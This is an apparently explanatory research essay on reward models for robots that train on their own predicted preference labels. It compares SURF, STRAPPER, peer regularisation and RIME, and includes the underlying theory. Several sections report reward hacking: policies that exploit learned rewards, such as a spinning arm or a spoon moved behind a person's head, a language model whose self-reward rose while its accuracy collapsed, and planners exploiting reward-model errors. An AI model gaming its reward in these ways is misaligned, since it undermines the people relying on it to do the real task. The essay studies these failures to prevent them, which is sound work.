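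Their remedy, called RLER, trains two or more copies of the model on different shares of the questions, pools their attempts, and merges the copies into one model at the end. When the copies' combined confidence is low, it gives partial reward to less common answers. When the majority answer is doubtful, it trains on fewer of the attempts that gave that answer. On six sets of competition mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 37.5% with RLER, against 35.3% with the best competing self-rewarding method and 38.9% when trained with the answer key. On the arithmetic problems, RLER with four copies reached 71.5%, more than 20 points below the model trained with the answer key. The arithmetic result is the safer guide, because the researchers generated those problems themselves so that the model could not have seen them before.

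A simpler remedy is to generate the labels once, before training, so that they don't change with the model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compared rewards based on the current model's majority vote with rewards based on the original model's majority vote, taken before training. Training on the fixed labels worked about as well and was considerably more stable. The fixed labels contain the original model's errors, but they can't gain new ones as the model changes.

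*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for one kind of closed loop, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already assigns to it. The paper also cites experiments in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. However, a large language model has learned a great deal from other data before the loop begins, while a robot's reward model often starts from random weights.

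### How the robot case differs

In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the same network produced the answers and graded them by vote. Rewarding a wrong answer made the network produce it more often, which gave that answer more votes the next time. In SURF, the policy is a separate network that plays no part in labeling which segment is better, and training it doesn't change the reward model's parameters.

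Although the reward model is separate from the policy, it still trains on its own predictions. Each hard label is the preference the reward model already predicts, just as a language model's majority vote is the answer it already gives most often. The policy affects the reward model only indirectly, by changing the behaviour in the buffer from which the next pairs are drawn.

The finding that undeserved rewards do the most harm doesn't apply directly to the reward model either. A wrong preference label pushes one segment's total reward up and the other's down with equal force, so at that stage errors towards too much reward and too little are balanced. An imbalance can arise later, because policy training favours behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

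The self-rewarding language models received no correct labels during training, whereas a robot's reward model usually keeps training on its human labels alongside its own.

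## When can self-generated labels teach a reward model anything?

A label that a reward model generates contains no new information about what people want, because its only evidence about people comes from human labels the model has already trained on. Yet SURF and FixMatch did better with self-generated labels than without them. Apart from side effects such as longer training, the gain has to come from the unlabelled behaviour, which shows which kinds of segment are common and which are rare. That information helps only when combined with an assumption about how preferences vary across the behaviour. If the assumption is wrong for a task, the labels can make the reward model worse.

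### Why unlabelled pairs need an assumption

Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), used likelihoods to explain why unlabelled examples are uninformative on their own. Training on a labelled pair makes the recorded answer more probable. Without a recorded answer, the likelihood has to include both possible answers, so it is $P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ A) = 1$. Its logarithm is zero whatever the parameters are, so the pair gives no reason to choose one reward model over another.

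*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) lists the assumptions usually used to justify learning from unlabeled examples. One is that examples in the same cluster have the same label, and a related one is that the boundary between two labels runs through a region with few examples. For preferences, the boundary consists of pairs whose two segments a person would find equally good, so the second assumption means that few pairs in the buffer are close calls. This is more plausible early in training than later, when most segments look nearly right.

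*Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) raises the more basic objection that unlabelled data shouldn't help when the input causes the label, because the distribution of inputs is then independent of the labelling rule. Unlabelled inputs can contain information about how to label them when the label causes the input, as in handwriting, where the intended digit determines the shape on the page. Preferences seem to fit the first case, since a person watches the segments before judging them.

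Self-generated labels may teach a reward model something about a robot task when the robot's behaviour falls into groups that matter to the person. For example, a window usually ends up open or shut, and someone who wants it open cares about that difference. This condition is much less likely to hold when a robot is learning how gently someone likes to be handed a cup, because the behaviour varies smoothly and nothing in it marks the point at which gentle becomes too slow.

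### How correct labels can outvote a wrong one

The drawer model from the previous section can show self-labelling at its best. The model weights progress and speed at 2 each, while the person cares only about progress. Suppose the unlabelled pool holds four pairs. In three of them, segment A is one unit ahead on progress and 0.8 units slower. In the fourth, A is one unit ahead and 1.1 units slower. The person would choose A in all four. The model's margins for A are 0.4 on the first three pairs and −0.2 on the fourth, so it labels three pairs correctly and one incorrectly.

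With a learning rate of 1 and no confidence threshold, one update on all four labels changes the weights to about (2.75, 1.53). The margin on the fourth pair is now about 1.07, and the model correctly chooses A with 74% confidence, because the three correct labels on similar pairs outweighed the wrong one.

With one pair of the first kind and three of the other, the weights become about (1.05, 3.17) and the model gets all four wrong. The two cases have the same human labels and starting weights, and differ only in the mix of unlabelled behaviour.

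### Entropy minimisation

Grandvalet and Bengio turned the assumption about close calls into a term in the loss. If the model gives segment A a probability of $p$, the entropy of its prediction is

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The entropy of a predicted label is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 0.58 at 0.73 and 0.06 at 0.99. Training minimises the loss on the human labels plus a weight $\lambda$ times the entropy on the unlabelled examples. To reduce the entropy term, the model has to move its decision boundary away from regions where examples are crowded. Grandvalet and Bengio show that a standard form of self-training is the special case where $\lambda$ is 1.

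The experiments used artificial data with two clusters in 50 dimensions, including 50 to 200 labelled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. Averaged over all settings, a classifier trained on the labelled examples alone had an error of 14.9%. Adding the entropy term reduced this to 14.1%, while labels for every example would have reduced it to 10.4%. Unlabelled data helped most when the classes overlapped little.

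Theory allows for larger gains on data like this. For linear classifiers and suitable mixtures of clusters, *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) proves that self-training can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible accuracy. The number of labels needed grows with the number of dimensions $d$, and the number of unlabelled examples grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the remaining gap takes about four times as much unlabelled data but no more labels.

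Grandvalet and Bengio also tested a case where the assumption is false because the true boundary cuts through the middle of each cluster. A mixture model, which treats each cluster as a class, got steadily worse as they added unlabelled data. The classifier with the entropy term did about as well as one trained on the labels alone, because they chose $\lambda$ by testing different values on held-out human-labelled examples and ended up with values close to zero. SURF fixes its loss weight in advance, so human labels can't lower it when the assumption is false.

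Whether self-generated labels help also depends on where the model starts. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) shows that repeated entropy minimisation behaves much like a clustering algorithm. When the cluster centres started in slightly the wrong place, the clusters were good at first but later mixed points from different classes. A reward model trained on ten comparisons may well start in the wrong place.

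### Expansion and separation

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, worked out when training on noisy self-generated labels removes errors instead of reinforcing them. In their setup, one model labels the data and a second model learns from those labels. The second model is also trained to give the same answer to neighbouring examples, which is called consistency regularisation. Two examples are neighbours if small permitted changes, such as a crop or a slight distortion, can make them identical.

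The theory needs two conditions. Expansion means that the examples of each class are well connected. If $V$ is any small group of examples from class $i$, and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the group together with all its neighbours, then

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

for some factor $c$ greater than 1. Separation means that few neighbours belong to different classes. More exactly, only a small share $\mu$ of examples have a true label that a permitted change could alter.

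Suppose the first model mislabels 5% of a class and $c$ is 4. The mislabelled examples and their neighbours then make up at least 20% of the class, so correctly labelled neighbours make up at least 15%. If the second model gives neighbours the same label, keeping the wrong labels on the 5% would mean contradicting the correct labels on the 15%. It would contradict fewer of the first model's labels by correcting the 5%.

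Wei and colleagues prove that the second model's error is at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\epsilon + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the labels. With $c = 6$ and 10% of the labels wrong, perfect separation guarantees an error of at most 4%. If $\mu$ is 2.5%, the bound rises to 10%, and the theorem no longer promises any improvement. A small failure of separation can therefore cancel the whole guarantee.

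The theorem also requires an expansion factor above 3 and, in each class, fewer than a third of the labels to be wrong. Guessing gets half of all preferences wrong, so the reward model must be well above chance before it starts generating labels. The theorem does not directly cover SURF, because SURF has no separate second model and generates new labels at every update.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a model trained on a first model's labels corrects that model's mistakes when it can't fit them without making additional errors. The second model can also improve on examples where the first was unsure, even if training leaves those examples out. This might explain how SURF could improve on pairs below its confidence threshold. However, the analysis concerns a strong, pretrained second model. A robot's reward model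 usually starts from random weights and may fit the mistakes easily.

### The similarity trap

Kang and colleagues argue in STRAPPER that separation fails for robot preferences. To put made-up numbers on their driving example, suppose a person values smooth driving at 1 point per step, crooked driving at 0.6 and hitting a pedestrian at −50. Over 50 steps, a smooth and safe drive is worth 50 points, a crooked but safe drive 30, and a smooth drive that hits a pedestrian in one step −1.

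The smooth drive beats the crooked one by 20 points if it avoids a collision and loses by 31 if it doesn't. The two smooth drives differ in only one step out of 50, so consistency regularisation may treat them as similar and push the model towards the same answer in both comparisons. A reward model could represent the right preferences by giving the collision a very low score, but it would have to learn to score that one step so low while the consistency term discourages sharp differences between similar segments.

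When a poorly trained reward model compares the two smooth drives directly, it scores them about equally and generates a label near 50–50. The next model trains on this label, which doesn't reflect the collision. Kang and colleagues expect such hard cases to get worse over successive rounds, citing *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021).

In one image experiment by Zhu, Luo and Liu, self-labelling improved accuracy on cars, which the classifier already recognised well, and reduced it on dogs, which it recognised poorly. They also trained a classifier to detect toxic comments and measured how much self-generated labels narrowed the performance gap between training on a few labels and training on fully labelled data. They grouped the comments by toxicity and the race mentioned. With 400 labelled comments, self-labelling narrowed the gap by 29% for the group that gained most and widened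 it by 14% for the group that lost most. With 800 labels and balanced data, no group was worse off.

These results make the claim about robots plausible but don't establish it. The theory in *The Rich Get Richer* covers a single round of self-labelling, and the STRAPPER experiments don't track accuracy on similar segments from round to round. A 50–50 label also keeps the margin near zero instead of reversing it, so the model may stay unsure about the hard case. Kang and colleagues also used a confidence threshold that dropped a large share of the unlabelled pairs, which would remove many 50–50 labels.

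Asking a person about the pair would help, but the usual method of choosing questions, which picks the pairs an ensemble disagrees about most, may not select it. *S-EPOA* (2024) shows that an ensemble disagrees most about segments with nearly equal true rewards, provided that each network's estimates scatter around the truth. If all the networks fail to detect the collision, they may all rate the two drives as equally good, and the program would be unlikely to send the pair to a person.

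### Locomotion and manipulation

In the STRAPPER experiments, consistency training improved on PEBBLE in locomotion but did poorly in manipulation. The experiments tested three versions: FixMatch, Noisy Student (in which a second network trains with added noise on the first network's labels), and a method without self-generated labels.

The similarity trap would produce this pattern, since a gripper that is slightly off can miss a handle, while a slightly different stride is still a good stride. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) later gave some support to this contrast. It found that the length of the compared segments made little difference to its methods, and suggests that locomotion is repetitive enough for short segments to capture what matters.

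But Kang and colleagues rescaled the robot's state by at most half a percent, which probably reversed few preferences. If one factor scales the whole state, as their formula suggests, the gripper and the handle move together and the distance between them barely changes. A more likely explanation is that consistency training made the learned reward too smooth for tasks in which a few millimetres matter. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they had three runs per task and didn't measure how often the rescaling changed the correct label.

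Researchers still use the consistency assumption in reward learning. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to predicted rewards, which should stay stable when the state and action change slightly. This assumption is reasonable for a walking robot's stride, but less so at the moment a gripper touches a handle.

### Peer regularisation

STRAPPER tries to counteract the trap by making the reward model more confident. Its method, peer regularisation, takes the label from one randomly chosen pair and attaches it to another pair. It then subtracts the loss on this mismatched example from the ordinary loss:

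$$L_{\text{peer}} = \mathbb{E}[\ell(A,B,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(A',B',y'')]$$

Here $y''$ is a label from an unrelated pair. A model that gives vague answers to everything has a low loss on mismatched labels, so subtracting that loss penalises vagueness.

The effect on a single pair is surprisingly simple. A mismatched label favours A half the time, because the order of the segments is arbitrary. If every pair has equal weight, the push on the margin $D$ is therefore

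$$(y-\sigma(D)) - \left(\tfrac12-\sigma(D)\right) = y-\tfrac12$$

The model's own prediction cancels out of the gradient, so a hard label now produces a gradient of magnitude ½ however confident the model already is. At a margin of 5, this is about 75 times the gradient from an ordinary self-generated label. A human label that contradicts the model also produces a gradient of magnitude ½, so its gradient is no longer 148 times that of a self-generated label on the same pair.

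Peer regularisation also changes the effect of soft labels. A soft label of 55% for segment A keeps pushing the second network's prediction past 55% towards 100%. Only the limits on the reward model's scores and the length of training stop the margin from growing.

On manipulation tasks, STRAPPER matched or outperformed SURF and the other baselines. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of peer regularisation, because STRAPPER also trains a second network on stored probabilities and SURF doesn't. On locomotion tasks, adding peer regularisation reduced performance. Kang and colleagues suggest that small differences rarely cause failure in locomotion, and that the added confidence made the robot explore too little.

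They also tested the simulated walker with imperfect scripted teachers like those in B-Pref. PEBBLE was sensitive to strong noise, and three other semi-supervised methods were unstable. STRAPPER was steadier and outperformed all four. It also compensated for a shortage of labels, even when many were wrong. Peer regularisation had reduced locomotion performance when the teacher was accurate, so its advantage on the walker may depend on having noisy labels to correct.

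### Does confidence solve the problem or hide it?

Peer regularisation comes from a method for learning from mislabelled data. In *Peer Loss Functions*, Liu and Guo (2019) proved that training on such data with their loss can produce the same classifier as training on correct labels, even if the error rate is unknown. The proof assumes that errors are equally likely for every example of a given class. A teacher who reverses one answer in ten at random fits this assumption, so the good results with noisy teachers are not surprising.

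Kang and colleagues argue that the noise from the similarity trap is independent of the data because it comes from the training process. This is hard to accept, since the trap by definition affects pairs of similar segments that have a decisive difference. Zhu, Luo and Liu, whom Kang and colleagues cite, treat the noise in self-generated labels as dependent on the example.

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020), in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, calculated how much it matters whether label errors are spread evenly or always fall on the same examples. Suppose two classes are equally common and 10% of the labels in each are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the paper's bound on the error of the best classifier under peer loss is zero. If the same 10% of examples always get the wrong label, the bound is 90%, which guarantees almost nothing. The real error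 would probably be nearer 10%, but it would fall on the examples whose labels needed correcting.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They mislabelled 60% of the training images, with errors that depended on the image. Ordinary training reached 59.8% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, peer loss reached 74.5%, and their own method, which estimates how the noise varies, reached 79.8%. So peer loss can help even when its assumption fails. However, the wrong labels came from a fixed procedure, not from an earlier version of the model being trained.

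For the two smooth drives, peer regularisation strengthens whichever preference the first network's label already shows. If training on human labels of other collisions leads the network to give the safe drive a probability of 55%, the term strengthens a correct but weak preference. If the network gives the fatal drive 55%, perhaps because that car was slightly faster, the wrong label becomes confident. Kang and colleagues argue that a confident label will be closer to the real one than a 50–50 label, but this is true only if the network's weak preferences are right more often than not. Their results on task performance don't show whether this condition holds.

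*Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) describes a method for robots that learn by imitation. The latest policy suggests new actions for recordings of the robot's earlier behaviour, and a program keeps the suggestions on which later versions of the policy agree. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, so the method trains towards a set of acceptable actions instead of one exact action, and it leaves out steps without enough support. A reward model could similarly leave the comparison between the two smooth drives unlabelled until a person has judged a collision.

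## How does the robot's own behaviour feed the loop?

In the drawer example, the mix of unlabelled behaviour decided whether self-labelling corrected the reward model's error or made it worse. That mix stays the same in a fixed dataset, but a robot that is still learning keeps changing it, because the policy trains on the reward model's scores and its new behaviour goes into the buffer. If the reward model overrates a behaviour, the robot does more of it. The reward model then labels pairs that contain this behaviour and ranks the overrated segments higher.

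### One round of the loop

The numbers in the following round are made up for illustration. The reward model still scores a segment as 2 × progress + 2 × speed, but the person cares only about progress in closing the drawer.

1. The policy trains on these scores. A segment in which the arm steadily pushes the drawer has a progress of 3 and a speed of 1, so it scores 8. A segment in which the arm sweeps back and forth through the air has a progress of 0 and a speed of 6.5, so it scores 13. No human label covers sweeping this fast, but the policy stumbles on it and learns to do it.
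2. Sweeping segments fill the buffer.
3. A program draws an unlabelled pair in which A is a steady push and B is a sweep. The margin is −5, as on the mislabelled pair in the earlier example, so the model labels B as better and the label passes SURF's threshold.
4. The reward model trains on its own labels. With a learning rate of 1, a hundred labels like this one change the weights for progress and speed from (2, 2) to about (1.75, 2.47).
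5. The program rescores the buffer. The push now scores about 7.7 and the sweep about 16.0, so the policy has even more reason to sweep.

The early human labels do little to prevent this drift. Suppose the preferred segment in one of them was one unit ahead on progress and half a unit faster. The model's margin on that pair was 3 before the round and is about 2.98 afterwards, so it still ranks the pair correctly. Training on the pair again would even raise the weight on speed slightly.

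The loop can break in several places. The policy may never discover sweeping, or the overrated behaviour may be harmless. A teacher who is still answering questions may see the sweeping and correct the error, so the danger is greatest when the teacher has stopped answering but the policy and reward model keep training.

Some current robot methods label the policy's latest behaviour automatically. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a new task without any human labels for it. The system pairs up segments from the current policy and labels them by matching them to labelled pairs from other tasks, giving less weight to pairs that are unlike the labelled ones. The network that represents preferences for this matching stays frozen, so, unlike in SURF, a change in the reward model's scores doesn't directly change the labels.

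*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model was trained on labels set by majority vote among its own answers. The average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them. A robot's behaviour and labels are less tightly linked, because its policy and reward model are separate.

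### The causal confusion study

A reward model can contain this kind of error even when it is trained on plenty of correct labels. Tien, He and colleagues showed this on three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

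For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then varied how often it acted at random, from never to always. This gave 324 trajectories of varying quality. They paired every trajectory with every other, and a scripted teacher labelled each of the 52,326 pairs. The reward model's input included all the information needed to work out the true reward. Finally, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

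| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate of policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success rate of policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| True return of policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return of policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
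| Learned return of policy trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows rule out the explanation that reinforcement learning failed to optimise the learned reward. The policies trained on that reward scored much higher on it than the policies that could do the task.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy reached speeds that the data didn't contain. In Feeding, the reward model had learned to reward reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of the distance between them. The two measures match as long as the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in most of the training data. Past the mouth, the distance grows but the signed difference keeps falling, so the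 robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. The scratching robot turned the last part of its arm in circles near the itch.

Increasing the number of labels from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was a partial exception, in that its learned reward no longer clearly favoured the worse policy with 7,140 or more labels. This is probably because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

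Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to the training data by penalising behaviour that a separate network classified as unfamiliar. This made the results worse, apparently because the policy could exploit that network's errors too. In another experiment, they repeatedly added correct labels for the latest policy's behaviour. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had a very low test error, but the policy still performed poorly.

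None of these experiments used self-generated labels, so they don't show that self-labelling causes such errors, only which errors the labels would repeat. In Reacher, the learned returns of the two policies differ by more than 40 points. If such a reward model labelled a typical pair with one trajectory from each policy, it would prefer the spinning arm with almost 100% confidence, and no confidence threshold would filter out the label.

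### Adding people's reasons

A preference label records which segment is better but not why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) respond to the causal confusion study in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* by collecting a short reason with each label. Suppose a person always prefers the robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The labels fit a preference for size and a preference for red equally well, but the reason "because it is larger" shows that the preference is for size.

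Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is $\phi^\top\theta$. During training, the method splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

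Each part contributes its own share of the reward. The usual cross-entropy loss applies only to the share from $\phi_\parallel$, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. A second term pushes the shares from $\phi_\perp$ to be equal for the two trajectories, which discourages reliance on colour. A third term keeps the reason's share from making up the whole reward. After training, the reward model needs only the trajectory and the task description, not a stated reason.

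The main test used simulated scenes with two cubes, in which the robot had to handle the larger one. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the correct trajectory. Some models trained on several tasks at once, including some where the larger cube was blue.

| Accuracy on the picking task with colours swapped | Model sees object properties | Model sees camera images |
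|---|---|---|
| Labels only, one task | 54.0% | 16.7% |
| Labels only, two tasks | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Labels and reasons, two tasks | 82.0% | 70.7% |
| Labels only, four tasks | 70.7% | 53.3% |
| Labels and reasons, four tasks | 77.3% | 96.0% |

With the original colours, the model that saw object properties and trained only on labels for one task was 98% accurate. For the two-task model, adding reasons helped more than adding labels. Going from 200 to 2,000 labels per task raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 69.3% without reasons, and from 73.3% to 91.3% with them. Reasons for only a quarter of the pairs were enough to reach 78.3%. In pulling, one of the four tasks, the model with reasons did slightly worse than the one without.

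A looser version of the method lets the remainders differ, as long as the reason accounts for more of the preference. It reached only 63.3% on the two-task picking test, but did better when the reasons varied from pair to pair. In a pushing task where the background colour had matched the labels during training, a model without reasons reached 23.3% after the backgrounds were swapped, compared with 79.3% for the looser version and 71.3% for the stricter one.

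Hwang and colleagues didn't use self-generated labels either, but we can estimate from their results how accurate such labels would be once the robot's surroundings change. The image model trained on one task without reasons would mislabel five pairs in six. The theorem by Wei and colleagues holds only if fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. Of the two-task models, only those trained with reasons would meet that condition on the swapped scenes.

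The experiments didn't test the loop. A program supplied both the labels and the reasons, and the policies trained on fixed recordings, so they couldn't feed new behaviour back to the reward model. Reasons would probably help more with the spinning arm than with the spoon. "The tip is closer to the target" rules out joint speed as the explanation. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" identifies the right quantity, but the reward model could still learn the signed difference, because hardly any example shows the spoon behind the head. Similarly, Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model helped greatly in Reacher but not in Feeding.

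### Why accuracy on old behaviour misses the error

Hwang and colleagues could test for the colour shortcut because they had planted it. The usual check for unknown errors is accuracy on held-out human labels, which come from the same behaviour as the training labels. Tien and colleagues tested their reward models on 1,770 such pairs. An accuracy of 97.6% means about 42 mistakes, but if none of the pairs shows a spoon behind the head, an error there isn't counted. Policy training, however, searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, so one badly overrated kind of behaviour can be enough to spoil the policy.

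Tien and colleagues measured this gap with EPIC, which calculates the distance between two reward functions over a given set of behaviour. One learned reward was 0.233 from the true reward on the behaviour used for reward learning, and 0.598 on the behaviour that appeared during policy training. For the reward learned by a larger network, the distances were 0.210 and 0.707. Someone choosing between the two by held-out performance would probably have picked the larger network, which generalised worse.

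Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found the same problem without training a policy at all. Their simulated robots plan by search. At each step, the planner generates 256 variations on the next 20 actions of a policy copied from recorded behaviour, scores them with a reward model learned from preferences, and averages them with more weight on the higher-scoring ones. Write $J$ for a plan's true return, $\hat J$ for its learned return, and $\eta$ for how strongly the planner favours high scores, so that each plan's weight is proportional to $e^{\eta \hat J}$. Then

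$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[J] = \operatorname{Cov}(J, \hat J)$$

where both sides use the planner's current weights. Searching harder therefore raises the average true return of the weighted plans only while the reward model ranks the planner's own favourites correctly.

Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to how well the reward model ranked the planner's proposals. A reward model trained on 500 synthetic labels for opening a drawer was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. The drawer opened in 18 of 20 runs with gentle search, but in only 11 of 20 with hard search. The arm often ended up in a corner of the workspace that the reward model scored highly but the recorded behaviour had never reached.

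Human labels gave an even more extreme result. One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing the true returns, called 55 of them ties, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. The resulting reward model had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, yet under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The copied policy opened it every time without any search. Further tests pointed to the ties, which were close pairs whose order the planner needed. A confidence threshold on self-generated labels would tend to leave out the same kind of pair, because the model's margin on a close call is usually small.

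Search doesn't always exploit the reward model. When the task was to open a window, harder search raised the true return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. But *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a general-purpose robot reward model overrated some failures and that training on its scores made those failures more common, so the problem isn't confined to small reward models trained on a few hundred labels.

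The human labels may also cover the wrong behaviour from the start. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked which pairs of segments PEBBLE sends to its teacher. In a simple navigation task, pairs chosen at random or by disagreement between reward models typically showed places the current policy no longer visited. In three locomotion tasks, the current policy was unlikely to take the actions in the segments the teacher compared. Asking the teacher about recent behaviour instead improved performance.

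Their error bound explains why this matters. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If the learned reward is wrong by $\epsilon$ on average over the states and actions that the policy visits, and the value estimate adds an error of $\alpha$, the average error in the estimated values is at most

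$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value they used, the bound allows a reward error to grow a hundredfold. The formula excludes errors in places the policy doesn't visit, so a reward model can improve on most of the buffer without helping the policy, or do well on the old human labels while $\epsilon$ grows.

Hu and colleagues also ran SURF, which scored higher than PEBBLE in nine of twelve locomotion comparisons but lower in all three manipulation tasks. When opening a drawer, SURF had a success rate of 47% and PEBBLE 58%. Results varied so much between runs that the manipulation figures are weak evidence, and the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of pairs caused the difference.

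Giving more weight to old labels that resemble current behaviour can reduce the mismatch without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses such weights to retrain a language model's reward model as the policy changes. The method significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it depends on having some relevant labels to emphasise. In the drawer example, no weighting of the early labels would correct the score for a fast sweep, because none of them compares a fast sweep with a steady push.

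## What happens when some of the human labels are wrong?

Self-generated labels extend whatever the reward model learned from the human labels, including any mistakes. SURF's own experiments used a teacher who never erred, so they couldn't measure this effect. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared SURF with PEBBLE using B-Pref's mistaken teacher, which reverses correct answers at random. The paper tested five error rates, up to 30%, with ten runs of each method at each rate. The averages below also include its own method, RIME.

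| Average over five error rates | PEBBLE | SURF | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 692 | 211 | 838 |
| Cheetah (return) | 605 | 341 | 602 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 | 126 | 416 |
| Button Press (success) | 50% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 19% | 16% | 52% |
| Hammer (success) | 26% | 11% | 42% |

SURF scored lower than PEBBLE on all six tasks. Self-labelling is a likely cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. SURF also crops its segments, and the results vary widely (SURF's average of 211 on Walker has a standard deviation of 195, partly because the average covers all five error rates). The comparison also lacks a run of SURF with an error-free teacher, and Bai and colleagues found that SURF did worse than PEBBLE even with such a teacher. Two other extensions of PEBBLE, RUNE and MRN, generate no labels and still scored lower than PEBBLE on every task. On the locomotion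 tasks, though, SURF scored lower than both, and much lower on Walker.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) repeated the comparison with error rates from 10% to 40%. When the errors were random, SURF scored below PEBBLE at every rate on all three locomotion tasks. On Cheetah, it earned 62% of PEBBLE's return at a 10% error rate and 30% at a 40% error rate, as one would expect if self-labelling multiplied the errors. But on the manipulation tasks, SURF scored higher in 8 of 12 comparisons. Three of its four losses came at a 40% error rate, where both methods had largely failed.

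The number of human labels may explain the difference. A reward model that matched a 10% error rate would be about 90% confident on a typical labelled pair, below SURF's threshold of 0.99. It can be more confident on other pairs because differences in predicted reward add up: if A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each with 90% confidence, then A beats D with 99.9%. Such labels are probably right. But a network with so few labels that it fits the wrong ones individually may confidently mislabel similar pairs. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the manipulation tasks had at least 20,000 labels each, while Walker and Cheetah had 1,000.

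### How RIME filters and reverses labels

RIME follows PEBBLE's procedure but screens the teacher's answers before the reward model trains on them. Write $p$ for the probability that the current reward model gives to the teacher's answer. The loss on that label is $-\ln p$, so an answer that the model finds implausible has a large loss. Each round of feedback goes as follows:

1. The teacher labels a new batch of pairs, and the program stores them with all the earlier ones.
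2. The program calculates the loss on every stored label.
3. It keeps the labels whose loss is below a moving threshold.
4. It reverses the labels whose loss is above 6.9, which means that $p$ is below one in a thousand.
5. It leaves out the labels in between. They stay in storage, so a later round can bring them back.
6. The reward model trains on the kept and reversed labels.

The moving threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so it gives the opposite answer at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

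$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, wrong labels have a loss of at least 2.35, so any threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 separates them from the correct ones. In practice nobody knows which labels are correct, so the program sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous round. It also adds an allowance that grows as the losses vary more, because new behaviour can make correct labels look surprising. The weight on this allowance shrinks during training.

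The argument depends on the model already predicting every correct label fairly well. But the model predicts poorly any correct label that would teach it something new, so that label also has a large loss. *Late Stopping* (2023) makes the same point about image classifiers, where mislabelled examples and correctly labelled but difficult ones can both have a large loss.

The threshold ended at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button Press, corresponding to probabilities of 38% and 49%. By then, the program kept few labels except those that matched the model's prediction or for which that prediction was close to 50%. The formula itself produces this result. Without the allowance, a threshold equal to the largest loss it lets through settles at about 0.70, or a probability of just under 50%.

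### A second form of circularity

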